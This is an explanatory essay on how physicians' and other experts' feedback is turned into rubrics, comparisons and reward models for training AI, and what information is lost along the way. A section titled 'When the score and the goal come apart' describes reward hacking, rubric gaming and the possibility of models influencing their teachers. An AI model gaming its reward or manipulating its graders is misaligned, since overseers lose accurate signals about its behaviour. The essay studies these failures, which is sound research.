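# What is lost between domain experts and AI engineers when feedback trains a learned objective

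## How expert judgement becomes a training objective

Many AI systems learn by optimising a score. In chess the score is easy to write down, and for software a computer can run the code and check whether it works. No such test exists for a medical answer, a legal memo or a lesson plan, so the people who build the system must derive the score from human judgement. Such a score is called a *learned objective* once a system starts to optimise it. When the task calls for a specialist, the judgement comes from a *domain expert*, such as a physician, chemist or teacher, who may know nothing about how AI systems work. An *AI engineer* builds or trains the system to do what the expert wants, and may never meet the expert.

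*This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes how Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, asks AI models questions from her decades of practice, such as whether a child with a cough or a fever should see a doctor. Some answers include things she would not have thought of. When an answer seems misleading, alarmist or unsafe to her, she writes a better one. She works through Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI laboratories. Its experts consult colleagues in their field, write a list of criteria called a *rubric*, and grade answers against it. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers that earn good grades.

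Four steps lie between a physician's reaction and the model's behaviour. Suppose a parent writes that a child has a temperature of 38.5 degrees, and the model recommends rest, fluids and a doctor's visit if the fever lasts three days. A physician rejects the answer.

1. *What the expert thinks.* The model never asked how old the child is. For a six-year-old the advice is reasonable; for a baby of two months it is dangerous. She may dislike the breezy tone as well, and some of her unease may be of a sort she cannot name.
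2. *What she records.* That depends on the form in front of her. She might click "bad", or "B is better than A", or mark the criterion "asks for the child's age" as unmet, or write a paragraph.
3. *What an engineer or a model makes of the record.* Somebody decides how heavily a missing question weighs against a clear and friendly explanation, how to merge her verdict with those of other physicians, and which records to throw out. Often a second AI model does part of this work.
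4. *What the trained system optimises.* A number. If the number does not depend on whether the model asked for the child's age, training gives the model no reason to ask.

*Intermediated feedback* is feedback that another person or model interprets before it reaches the system. Interpretation can lose what a physician meant, but it can also improve on what she wrote, for instance when an engineer notices that two of her criteria contradict each other.

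### Rewards, policies and rubrics

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a score for each, and shifts its behaviour towards those that scored well. The rule that assigns the scores is the *reward function*. The rule being trained is the *policy*, which maps situations to actions or, in a chatbot, prompts to answers.

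Traditionally a designer writes the reward function by hand. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why this is difficult. In many applications, success is hard to define formally. Even when a designer can define it, it may happen too rarely for the system to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for behaviour that usually accompanies success, but the system may then learn that behaviour without succeeding. A *reward model* replaces the handwritten function with a neural network or other model that learns from human judgements which behaviour deserves a high reward. Chemists who search for drug molecules by computer call the formula that rates candidate molecules and steers the search a *scoring function*.

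A rubric can also serve as the reward function. The simplest way is to give each criterion a weight, add up the weights of the criteria an answer meets, and divide by the total weight. Suppose the fever rubric has three criteria: asks for the child's age (weight 5), lists warning signs (3), and recommends fluids (2). An answer that meets every criterion except the first scores 5 out of 10, or 0.5. If the engineer had given the first criterion a weight of 1, the same answer would score 5 out of 6, or 0.83, even though the physician's list of criteria hadn't changed.

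*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) applied this idea to medicine and science, with 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, each labelled by importance as essential, important, optional or pitfall. An *LLM judge*, a large language model that grades outputs against criteria or instructions, can check the criteria one at a time or consider them all together and return a single score. Because human-written rubrics were scarce in these fields, the researchers used language models to write them from reference answers. Any expertise in the rewards therefore came from the reference answers, and the model-written rubrics determined which parts of an answer mattered and how much.

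### Learning from comparisons

Writing criteria takes time, and people are often better at choosing between two things than at putting a number on either. A *pairwise comparison* records only which of two outputs a person prefers. It is a form of *binary feedback*, meaning a judgement with two possible values. To turn a pile of comparisons into a reward model, engineers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

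P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards that the model assigns to the two outputs, and P is the predicted probability that a person will prefer A. Elo ratings in chess follow the same logic, since the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

If the reward model gives answer A a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, the formula yields 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. This is a prediction that about 73 out of 100 physicians would choose A. If the rewards are equal, the prediction is an even split, and if A's reward is 3 higher, it is about 95 out of 100 for A. The prediction depends only on the gap between the rewards, so rewards of 102 and 101 give the same result as 2 and 1.

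Training runs the calculation backwards, starting from people's choices and looking for rewards that would have made those choices likely. For each comparison, the computer calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given to the person's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the physician picks A, as predicted, and 1.31 if she picks B. The computer then adjusts the two rewards in proportion to the probability the model had given to the option the person did not choose, so picking B moves them nearly three times as far as picking A. After many comparisons, the network has learned to assign rewards to outputs that nobody has compared, and those rewards can train a policy. However, each comparison conveys at most one bit of information and does not record the reason for the choice.

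*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, two groups had independently introduced reinforcement learning from preferences in 2011. The 2017 paper extended the idea to deep neural networks and to much harder tasks in Atari games and simulated robotics. Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted and was trained on the latest version of the reward model, a person watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of its behaviour and said which was better, and the reward model was updated to fit the answers so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, even though nobody knew how to write a reward function for that movement.

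Christiano and colleagues designed this method so that "non-expert users" could teach the system, which was one of their four stated design goals. Their contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then judged several hundred to several thousand pairs, spending an average of three to five seconds on each. This is sensible for backflips, since anyone can see whether a robot has landed on its feet. But the fever answer would easily pass such a test, because it is fluent and calm, and its defect is that it leaves out a question.

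Several small engineering decisions in the 2017 system can also lose information when the person giving feedback is a specialist. Raters could declare two clips equally good, which the system recorded as a tie, or say that they could not compare them, in which case it discarded the pair. A physician who cannot choose between two answers because neither asks for the child's age has noticed the most important flaw in both, but this procedure would discard her observation. The researchers also assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, since people make mistakes even on easy pairs. The predicted probability that a rater prefers one clip therefore never rises above 95%, however large the gap in reward, which limits the damage from a single odd answer. This is statistically sound for contractors watching robots, but it treats a tired contractor's mistake the same way as the dissent of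 the one specialist who spotted a hazard.

None of this counts against the method for the tasks it was tested on. The goal was to come close to a system trained on the true reward, using 700 comparisons for each robotics task, and on some tasks human feedback did better than the true reward. The difficulty arises when engineers use the same arrangement for work in which the skill lies in recognising a good result.

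### When the score and the goal come apart

A system that optimises a number will find ways to raise it that its designers did not intend, which is called *reward hacking*. Kaufmann and colleagues collect examples from games and simulations: systems that gathered intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, quit a game early to avoid losing points, or exploited faults in the simulated physics. These systems needed neither malice nor much ability, because the reward function failed to describe the task and training reinforced whatever scored well.

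Learning the reward from people partly guards against flawed objectives. Christiano and colleagues found that fresh comparisons during training kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, because people saw the strange new behaviour and marked it down. This safeguard depends on people being able to see what is wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a continuing debate about whether a system might learn to exploit errors in human judgement, or to influence its teachers to give feedback that is easier to satisfy.

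Rubrics have the same weakness in a different place. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for a failure in medical tasks where LLM judges award high marks on a criterion even though the answer lacks the information or action it requires. In the fever case, an answer might stress how much a child's age matters but never ask for it. Giving credit for this trains the policy to talk about age. *Health-SCORE* (2026), which also trains health models on rubric scores, lists a potential risk that models will learn to exploit features visible in the rubric without giving better answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which reports experiments on public medical benchmarks, is named after this problem. In all these cases the physician's criterion may be sound, and the fault arises when it is converted into a score.

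A small omission early on can matter a lot because an optimiser uses only the score, whereas a human assistant would fill gaps in the list of criteria with common sense. The harder the optimiser searches, the more likely it is to find answers that satisfy the list but would appal the person who wrote it.

### The older bottleneck

AI researchers faced a version of this problem decades before anyone trained a reward model. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere worked with doctors and other specialists to build expert systems, which used handwritten if-then rules to automate tasks such as diagnosis. A *knowledge engineer*, rather than the specialists, usually coded the rules after interviewing the specialists, having them think aloud while they solved cases, or asking them to sort cards bearing the concepts of their field into groups. A rule for the fever case might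 read: if the child is younger than three months and has a temperature of 38 degrees or more, then advise medical care at once.

As these systems grew from demonstrations into industrial products, their builders found that getting knowledge out of specialists and into rules was among the most critical parts of the work. This difficulty became known as the *knowledge acquisition bottleneck*. It led to its own research field, which included tools that let experts write rules without a knowledge engineer.

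When a system learns from comparisons, the expert chooses between answers and the computer infers what her choices have in common. This seems to remove the bottleneck, because she no longer has to state any rules, but it also makes errors harder to find. With written rules, a physician could read the one about infants, see that somebody had typed "three years" for "three months", and have it corrected. She cannot read a reward model, because it consists of the numerical settings of a neural network. If the model has learned to score long answers higher, she will find out only from the behaviour of the trained system, if at all. Rubrics make the objective partly readable again, but they also require experts to put their expertise into words.

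### How laboratories buy expertise in 2026

That labour is now an industry. Josh Dzieza's feature *You Could Be Next* (2026), which 凤凰网 published in Chinese as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), traces the demand to the success of AI in programming, where a computer can test the output and a model can improve by trial and error. A computer can't test a financial analysis or an advertisement this way, so AI companies have paid billions of dollars to have professionals write down in detail what good work in their fields consists of. In a standing listing for designers and other creative professionals, Mercor tells applicants, "Your standards and expertise become the rubric that frontier AI is graded against." Its closed post for a *Rubrics Writer / Auditor* now directs applicants to that listing.

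Spending on expert judgement has grown fast. In February 2026 Gold reported that Mercor was paying its experts more than $1 million a day. By August, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* found that Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for physicians and $60 to $150 for lawyers, compared with an average of $31 for AI trainers in general. Mercor's chief executive puts demand at three to four times what the company can supply. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* relays a Bloomberg report that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys that rate. Laboratories evidently think expert judgement is worth having, and these prices give them a strong reason to collect it in whatever form takes the least time.

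OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 260 physicians in 60 countries have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. The physicians describe ideal behaviour and point out failures, and their feedback then "becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria" for researchers. OpenAI presents these rubrics as a way to measure progress and improve responses, but does not specify whether they also supply the reward in training. In a comparison covering 3,500 reviewed responses, a panel of physicians rated the newer model's answers above those that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access.

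Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning". The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 adds that Anthropic finds workers through "data work platforms" and that they choose between outputs, evaluate safety and try to provoke failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), citing the company's own risk report, gives figures of roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026, with outside vendors doing the vetting. There is no public information on how many of these people were specialists, or in what fields. Anthropic told Stanford CRFM, for its *Anthropic Transparency Report*, that its human data come from internal teams and a variety of vendors, but kept further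 details private. The assessors found no current instructions to the people who produce the data.

Vendors put more people and more distance between experts and engineers. A writer whom 凤凰网 calls Katya joined a Mercor project in which several hundred workers composed questions that a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each, and listed in detail the criteria that made it ideal. One task took hours. Other workers reviewed the results before they went to a laboratory that the managers called only "the client". Nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for. A reviewer may well have caught her mistakes, but she had to decide what made an answer ideal without knowing its purpose.

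The client also decides how long workers can spend on each task. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert who started on a project for a leading laboratory with little human guidance. After the expert had got used to the work, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task. Workers who exceeded the limit lost their pay for that task, so experts who needed longer to explain what was wrong with an answer had to work unpaid.

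## What experts can and cannot say about good work

More time and better pay would not remove every obstacle. Even with a whole afternoon and a blank page, the physician in the fever case might not write down everything she knows about good advice. She may not have words for some of it, or she may sincerely give reasons that had little to do with her verdict. She may also not know what she wants from such an answer until she has read a few. These problems arise before anyone records a label, so neither the label nor the engineer causes them.

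### Knowing more than one can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term *tacit knowledge* for skill that a person can use but cannot fully put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he summarized this by saying that we can know more than we can tell. *Personal Knowledge* (1958) gives the example of a medical student listening to a radiologist discuss chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and some blotches, and the talk seems to be about nothing on the screen. After some weeks of looking and listening, the student begins to see the lungs, and then old scars and signs of disease. The radiologist's words were accurate all along, but they made sense only to someone who was learning to see what they referred to.

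A rubric gives a grader written criteria, but not the experience that comes from weeks of looking at examples. Comparisons have an advantage because experts can make them without explaining their choices. A radiologist can pick the better of two reports this way, and a chemist who judges molecules as a whole can pick the better of two molecules. Tacit knowledge is therefore at least as much of a problem for written criteria as for binary labels.

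Some knowledge stays unspoken only because nobody asks for it. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe observed the builders of expert systems and found that they treated knowledge as a set of rules that hold in any context, so they often consulted only one expert or a handful. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers on machine learning systems and found that researchers still mostly use experts as a source of textbook knowledge that a person can memorise and reproduce. An earlier version of the review, *(Re)Defining Expertise in Machine Learning Development* (2023), covered 96 papers. Experts labelled data or served as data subjects in 25 of them and helped decide what the system should do in two.

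### Reasons that come after the judgement

When experts do explain themselves, the explanation may be wrong. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made the classic case for this in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers inspected four identical pairs of stockings and chose the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everybody denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such situations give a reason that seems plausible for a choice like theirs, without observing their own thinking.

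Expert work offers a possible parallel. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine specialists in language technology and IT who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and market size. The specialists later wrote down their criteria. The researchers tried to make a small language model reproduce each specialist's scores, first by editing it with a description of the specialist's background and then by adding the criteria. Adding the criteria made the match worse for seven of the nine. In the worst case, the share of scores the model matched exactly fell from about 32% to 18%.

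One would expect this result if the specialists' stated criteria differed from the ones they had used, and Lin and colleagues note that answers written after the scoring may be rationalisations. But the result may also reflect a small model's poor handling of long instructions, so it is weak evidence about the experts. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also reports that evaluators of AI answers gave different explanations even when their scores were unanimous, so an engineer who saw only the scores would conclude that they agreed. The evaluators tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were relevant.

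Experts' stated reasons still have some value. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University how much they cared about each of eight qualities in a research idea, such as originality and clarity. The team then weighted each researcher's ratings on those qualities by these answers, and the weighted ratings strongly predicted the researcher's overall score. This may be partly because somebody who likes an idea will probably rate it well on most of the eight, in which case almost any sensible weights would predict the score.

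### Criteria that change during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) described a different problem, which they named *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading.

The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a language model's outputs. It suggests criteria and asks the user to grade some outputs thumbs up or thumbs down. Meanwhile, it writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions to an LLM judge, and keeps the ones that best match the user's grades. Nine practitioners who had built systems with language models tried it for up to 40 minutes each while thinking aloud. They had to check whether a model had correctly picked out up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each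 of 100 tweets.

Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not foreseen, but in EvalGen they had to finish the round and start a new one first. Five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two began with the rule that every extracted entity must be a proper noun, but after seeing the model's output, both wanted to require only that most of them were. Another wondered whether the model should be allowed to list "Nike" when the tweet contained only the hashtag #Nike, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so those two grades did not reflect the participant's actual opinion.

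The study provides limited evidence because it involved only nine people and one short task, and the participants were software developers judging tweets, not specialists judging work in their own field. But the phenomenon is familiar, and Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers often revise a marking scheme after seeing what students write.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, examined whether specialists' criteria drift once they read a model's answers. Five dietitians and five mathematics teachers each read three requests from their field, such as one for dietary advice for a woman with Crohn's disease, and wrote criteria for a good answer. They then read three model-written answers to each request and revised or extended their lists. The criteria did drift, as when one dietitian ruled out the paleo diet after an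 answer recommended it for weight loss. None of the dietitians' initial criteria dealt with whether an answer was easy to understand, but after reading the answers they wrote an average of 4.2 such criteria each.

The pattern was reversed for criteria about asking the client follow-up questions. Dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 of these before they saw any answers and 0.6 afterwards. They had less left to add by then, but the figures also fit the fever case, where the model's fault was a question it never asked. A specialist thinks of what she would need to know when she imagines a patient, but a fluent answer gives her plenty of other things to comment on. An engineer who collects criteria only by showing people outputs may hear less about what the outputs leave out.

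Reading the answers also made the criteria more similar, as dietitians, teachers, lay users and language models all began to describe features of the answers they had just seen. After reading an answer that opened by calling a breakfast cereal a poor choice, one dietitian wrote that a good answer should give its verdict right away. She may have recognised something she had always valued, or she may have taken the example in front of her as the standard. Szymanski and colleagues compare the second possibility to overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training examples.

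In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) also watched 12 practitioners discover their criteria as they went along. The researchers then built a scoring tool that derives criteria from the data and lets users edit them. Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation tried it and quickly came to trust the criteria it proposed. The tool saves experts from starting from nothing, but they may accept criteria that differ from those they would have written themselves.

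### Why experts disagree

Whether asking several experts corrects for the quirks of one depends on why they disagree. If a physician misreads a temperature, her colleagues' votes will correct the error. If two psychiatrists have different ideas about how to talk to a suicidal patient, neither has made an error, and a vote only decides whose approach the system will follow. If a dermatologist has to guess about fever in infants, she should leave the question to a paediatrician.

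Many studies measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a safety test for AI in cancer care, two oncologists sorted 50 cases into four categories and agreed on 34 of them, or 68%. Given how often each oncologist used each category, they would have agreed on 28.4% by chance, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.284) / (1 − 0.284), or 0.55. Agreement varied by category. One oncologist labelled 20 cases "unsupported", and the other gave 19 of them the same label. The first oncologist also labelled ten cases as having insufficient information, and the other agreed on one.

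It is hard to know how much disagreement comes from error, because few studies ask the same expert twice. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites one study in which pathologists who looked at the same breast biopsies twice repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time. The paper's own analysis covers HealthBench, a large test of AI health answers in which 186 physicians judged whether answers met given criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Most cases had two graders, who marked 77% of criteria as met. Two people who graded at random at that rate would split on about 35% of cases.

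Physicians disagreed more often when the user's question lacked context or was unclear than when the medicine itself was ambiguous. They split on 28.0% of cases with unclear or incomplete questions and 13.4% of cases with ambiguous medicine, compared with 13.2% when the question involved no uncertainty. The fever question lacks context, so a physician who pictures a six-year-old and one who pictures a baby will grade the same answer differently even if they agree about the medicine. However, missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

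Psychiatrists seem to disagree more deeply. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to invented mental health messages on eight factors, using shared instructions and a calibrated rubric. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is near 0 when raters do not consistently tell good responses from bad ones and reaches 1 when their scores are identical. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a bad response can do the greatest damage, and least about attention deficit disorder.

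The gaps between raters also ran consistently in one direction and reached 1.69 points on a five-point scale, which random slips would not produce. In interviews, the psychiatrists described coherent but incompatible approaches. One put safety first, one aimed above all to keep the person engaged, and one gave more weight to culture. Nisbett and Wilson's doubts apply to these interviews, and a more lenient rater can also produce a consistent gap. But if Jafari and colleagues are right, averaging these ratings yields a compromise that no psychiatrist would defend. Pairwise comparisons have the same problem. If half of a group prefers answer A and half prefers B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives both the same reward, just as it would if everyone thought them equally good.

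### Advisers who are reliable only in part

Differences in specialty can look like differences of opinion in the data. For *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients in 41 scenarios. The gastroenterologist among them marked 22 scenarios as "comparable", most of them outside that specialty. Agreement among the three was much higher on the other 19. The gastroenterologist had apparently used "comparable" to mean "I can't tell", but a reward model trained on such labels would learn that the two options were equally good. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) gave its ten physicians a separate option for cases they lacked the expertise to judge. The physicians used it more often as questions became harder. Seven of nine LLM judges with the same option used it in at most 0.51%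 of their evaluations.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, put this situation into mathematical form. They start from the Bradley–Terry formula and add a number, β, for the adviser's reliability:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (r(B) − r(A))))

This is the ordinary formula when β is 1, and the adviser chooses at random when β is 0. If A's reward is 3 higher than B's, an adviser with a β of 1 picks A about 95% of the time, and one with a β of 0.1 picks it about 57% of the time. In the Expertise Problem, β depends on both the adviser and the pair. It is highest at the centre of an adviser's specialism and falls outside it. The learning system is not given β, so it has to learn which adviser to ask about which pairs.

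The researchers tested this with four simulated advisers and two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. When the system chose an adviser at random for each comparison, its final scores averaged 396 on the pole and 259 on walking. When it always chose the adviser with the highest β, the averages rose to 756 and 890. The pole results varied widely over the five runs, so the improvement in walking is clearer.

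For some pairs of answers, no adviser can say which is better. Suppose one answer mishandles an infant's fever and another overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs. A paediatrician understands the first fault and a pharmacologist the second, but neither may be able to say which answer is worse. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid such comparisons by pairing similar behaviours. That raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the pole score to 580, possibly because the system learns little from near-identical behaviours. They then chose similar pairs on which several reward models disagreed, and scored 794 on the pole and 939 on walking.

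These experiments show how much a system can lose by treating all advisers alike, but not how to avoid that loss. The researchers told the system each adviser's β, which nobody can do for real people. All four advisers also shared one true reward function, which rules out real differences of view. An adviser outside their specialism could do no worse than guess, whereas a real physician may be confidently and consistently wrong about an unfamiliar field.

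To apply the idea to real data, an engineer would at least need to know each expert's specialty. Díaz and Smith found that 38 of the 96 papers in their 2023 review gave no explicit reason for their choice of experts, and when a paper mentioned medical experts, readers often could not tell whether they were cardiologists or ophthalmologists. Borgohain and Mariathas also lacked this information, so they inferred each physician's specialty from the cases the physician had graded. They found no difference in disagreement between cases inside and outside that specialty, but warn that this rough method could easily miss a real effect.

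### Whether there is a fixed target

Training on comparisons assumes that an expert's preferences exist before anyone asks about them. The Bradley–Terry formula treats each choice as a noisy reading of an existing reward. Criteria drift casts doubt on this assumption. If a dietitian forms her standards partly from the answers she reads, whoever selects those answers helps set her standards. Training makes the problem worse because the changing policy produces new kinds of answers, from which she forms new criteria. Her old labels then record what she thought of an earlier policy. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle even if people graded for longer. They compare graders to judges in court, whose standards keep developing as new cases arrive, and they ask whether there is any "ground truth" set of labels to elicit.

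Zhang and colleagues tested how steady such judgements are. Each of their 63 researchers rated the same human-written idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without knowing that it would return. The intraclass correlation between the two ratings was 0.586, which is moderate. A single researcher's score would have to move by about 4.4 points on the ten-point scale before one could be confident that their opinion had changed. Between the two rounds, the team tuned an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to select new ideas. These scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points even though the idea had not changed. After the team subtracted each person's own shift, no gain remained.

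They interpret this as drift. Inconsistency fits the data about as well, since the average shift of 0.44 points could be due to chance. The weight researchers gave to originality, clarity and the other qualities did not detectably change either. People can rate a single idea inconsistently and still value the same qualities in ideas generally.

For many tasks, experts do seem to share a stable standard that could be recovered from their judgments. The ten physicians whom Philipp and colleagues recruited worked independently and reached an average kappa of 0.612 on whether short answers to medical examination questions were correct. Having a reference answer must have helped them agree. They agreed far less about how difficult the questions were. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports a similar contrast in ten scenarios that two patient actors each completed.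 Rankings of the human and AI doctors matched closely across the two actors on history-taking and the detection of warning signs, but poorly on whether the doctor had explained things clearly.

An expert can also change her criteria without changing her mind about what she wants. Suppose the physician adds "asks for the child's age" only after reading an answer that fails to ask. She would have accepted that criterion the day before, and the answer reminded her of it. The developers who wanted to relax "all proper nouns" to "most" seem to have lowered their standard to what the model could do. Both changes count as criteria drift, but only the physician's brings the recorded criteria closer to what she wanted from the start.

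An engineer who trains a model to catch warning signs probably has one target, but an engineer who must decide how directive a chatbot should be with a suicidal user may have several, and somebody will have to choose among them. One way to test whether there are several is to give the same experts some of the same cases again, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. If each expert gives the same verdict twice and they still differ from one another, collecting more labels will not settle the disagreement. HealthBench contains 60,896 physician judgements, but no physician graded the same case twice.

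## How much a yes-or-no answer can tell a learning system

Suppose the physician has a settled view of the fever answer and would give the same verdict next week. Her form has only two buttons, so her verdict can convey at most one bit of information, however detailed her view is. But people often answer a yes-or-no question faster and more accurately than they can pick a number, which can make up for the smaller amount of information in each answer.

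### Counting the bits

The unit of information is the *bit*, the amount one learns from the toss of a fair coin. If a physician approves a share p of the answers she sees, each of her verdicts carries on average

H(p) = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

bits. This quantity is the *entropy* of the verdict, and it measures how hard the verdict is to guess in advance. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5, so no question with two possible answers can yield more than that on average. Predictable verdicts yield less. If the model improves until she approves 95% of its answers, each click carries only 0.29 bits. Her rare rejections are then worth 4.3 bits apiece, but she has to read about nineteen acceptable answers for each one.

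Mistakes lower the figure further. Suppose she approves half the answers and a quarter of her clicks are wrong at random, because she is tired or misreads something. Each click then carries 1 − H(0.25), or 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits. About four-fifths of the information is lost because nobody knows which clicks are wrong.

Suppose an engineer wants an expert to rank ten answers from best to worst by comparing them two at a time. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings, so identifying one takes log2(10!) = 21.8 bits. Without mistakes, the expert would need at least 22 comparisons. If a quarter of her choices are wrong, each comparison provides at most 0.19 bits, so she needs at least 21.8 / 0.19, or about 115. Ten answers form only 45 pairs, so she would have to judge each pair two or three times on average, and repetition helps only if she doesn't make the same mistake each time. The real number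 would be higher, because 115 assumes that the engineer always shows her the most informative pair.

A form with more options can collect more information per answer. A five-point scale can carry up to 2.3 bits and a slider with 21 positions up to 4.4, but answers reach these limits only if the expert uses all the positions equally often and always means the same thing by each one.

### What a rejection leaves out

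If the physician judges answers by five criteria, each either met or unmet, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible combinations. If she clicks "bad" whenever an answer fails at least one criterion, the click rules out only the combination in which all five are met, leaving 31 possible sets of faults. She could supply up to 5 bits by marking each criterion separately.

In practice, some combinations of faults are more likely than others. If each of the five faults occurs independently in one answer out of ten, about 80% of rejected answers have only one fault. Even then, the fault could be any of the five, because an answer that never asks the child's age gets the same label as one with a breezy tone.

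A learning system can recover some of the reasons behind experts' yes-or-no labels by comparing many labels. If physicians more often reject answers that don't ask the child's age, a reward model can learn that pattern. But this works only if the faults sometimes occur separately in the data. When the answers that don't ask the child's age are also the short ones, the labels fit "short answers are bad" equally well, and training may produce longer answers instead. Experts can remove the ambiguity by naming the fault, but this takes them more time. An all-or-nothing label also gives the model no credit for fixing four faults out of five, which can slow training.

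A comparison doesn't record whether either answer is good. If a physician compares two dangerous answers, she still picks a winner, and the record looks the same as if both had been excellent. Labeling each answer "good" or "bad" would have shown that both were bad, but not which was better.

### One grave error against two small gains

Neither kind of binary label records how much a difference matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) is about this limitation. Feedback is *ordinal* if it gives only an order, and *cardinal* if it also gives the size of the difference.

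They illustrate the problem with two models and three prompts. On the first prompt, model A avoids a critical medical error that model B makes. On the other two, B's answers have slightly better style. If avoiding the error is worth 100 and each gain in style is worth 0.2, model A is far better overall, by 100 to 0.4. But a list of which model won on each prompt shows two wins for B and one for A.

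They use this to give a short proof that no algorithm relying only on ordinal comparisons of answers can always pick the model its developer would prefer.

1. Take two models that differ on only two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to one prompt, and the second gives the better answer to the other.
2. Imagine two developers who agree about which answer is better on each prompt. One of them cares more about the first prompt and so prefers the first model. The other cares more about the second prompt and prefers the second model.
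3. Since they agree on every individual comparison, both developers produce exactly the same dataset, however many comparisons they make.
4. An algorithm that receives the same data returns the same model. That model is the wrong choice for one of them.

More labels of the same kind cannot help, because they don't show how much each prompt matters relative to the others. Asking people to compare whole models would settle this directly, but Whitfill and Slocum point out that a labeller might need weeks to decide between two general-purpose chatbots.

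The theorem concerns what an algorithm can guarantee, so an ordinal method may still choose correctly most of the time. The theorem also matters only when a developer cannot have the best answer to every prompt at once. To check whether such conflicts occur, the two researchers followed 100 held-out examples during a training run with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. The average loss, which measures how badly the model fits the comparisons, fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples was higher than at the start. Training had improved the fit on other examples at the expense of these, and the data did not contain the information needed to judge whether that trade was a good one.

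### Why Bradley–Terry does not supply the missing size

The Bradley–Terry formula turns comparisons into rewards of different sizes, based on how consistently people choose one option over another. Where their choices never vary, the comparisons show only the order of the options.

Most preference datasets contain a single judgement of each pair, which is not enough to estimate how often people would prefer one answer to the other. Fitted to that judgement alone, the gap in reward between the two answers would be infinite, whatever the answers were. A reward model avoids this by fitting all the pairs together, so its estimate of each gap also depends on which other pairs the network treats as similar. If the network groups the fever answer with other polite answers about childhood illness, the missing question hardly affects the estimate.

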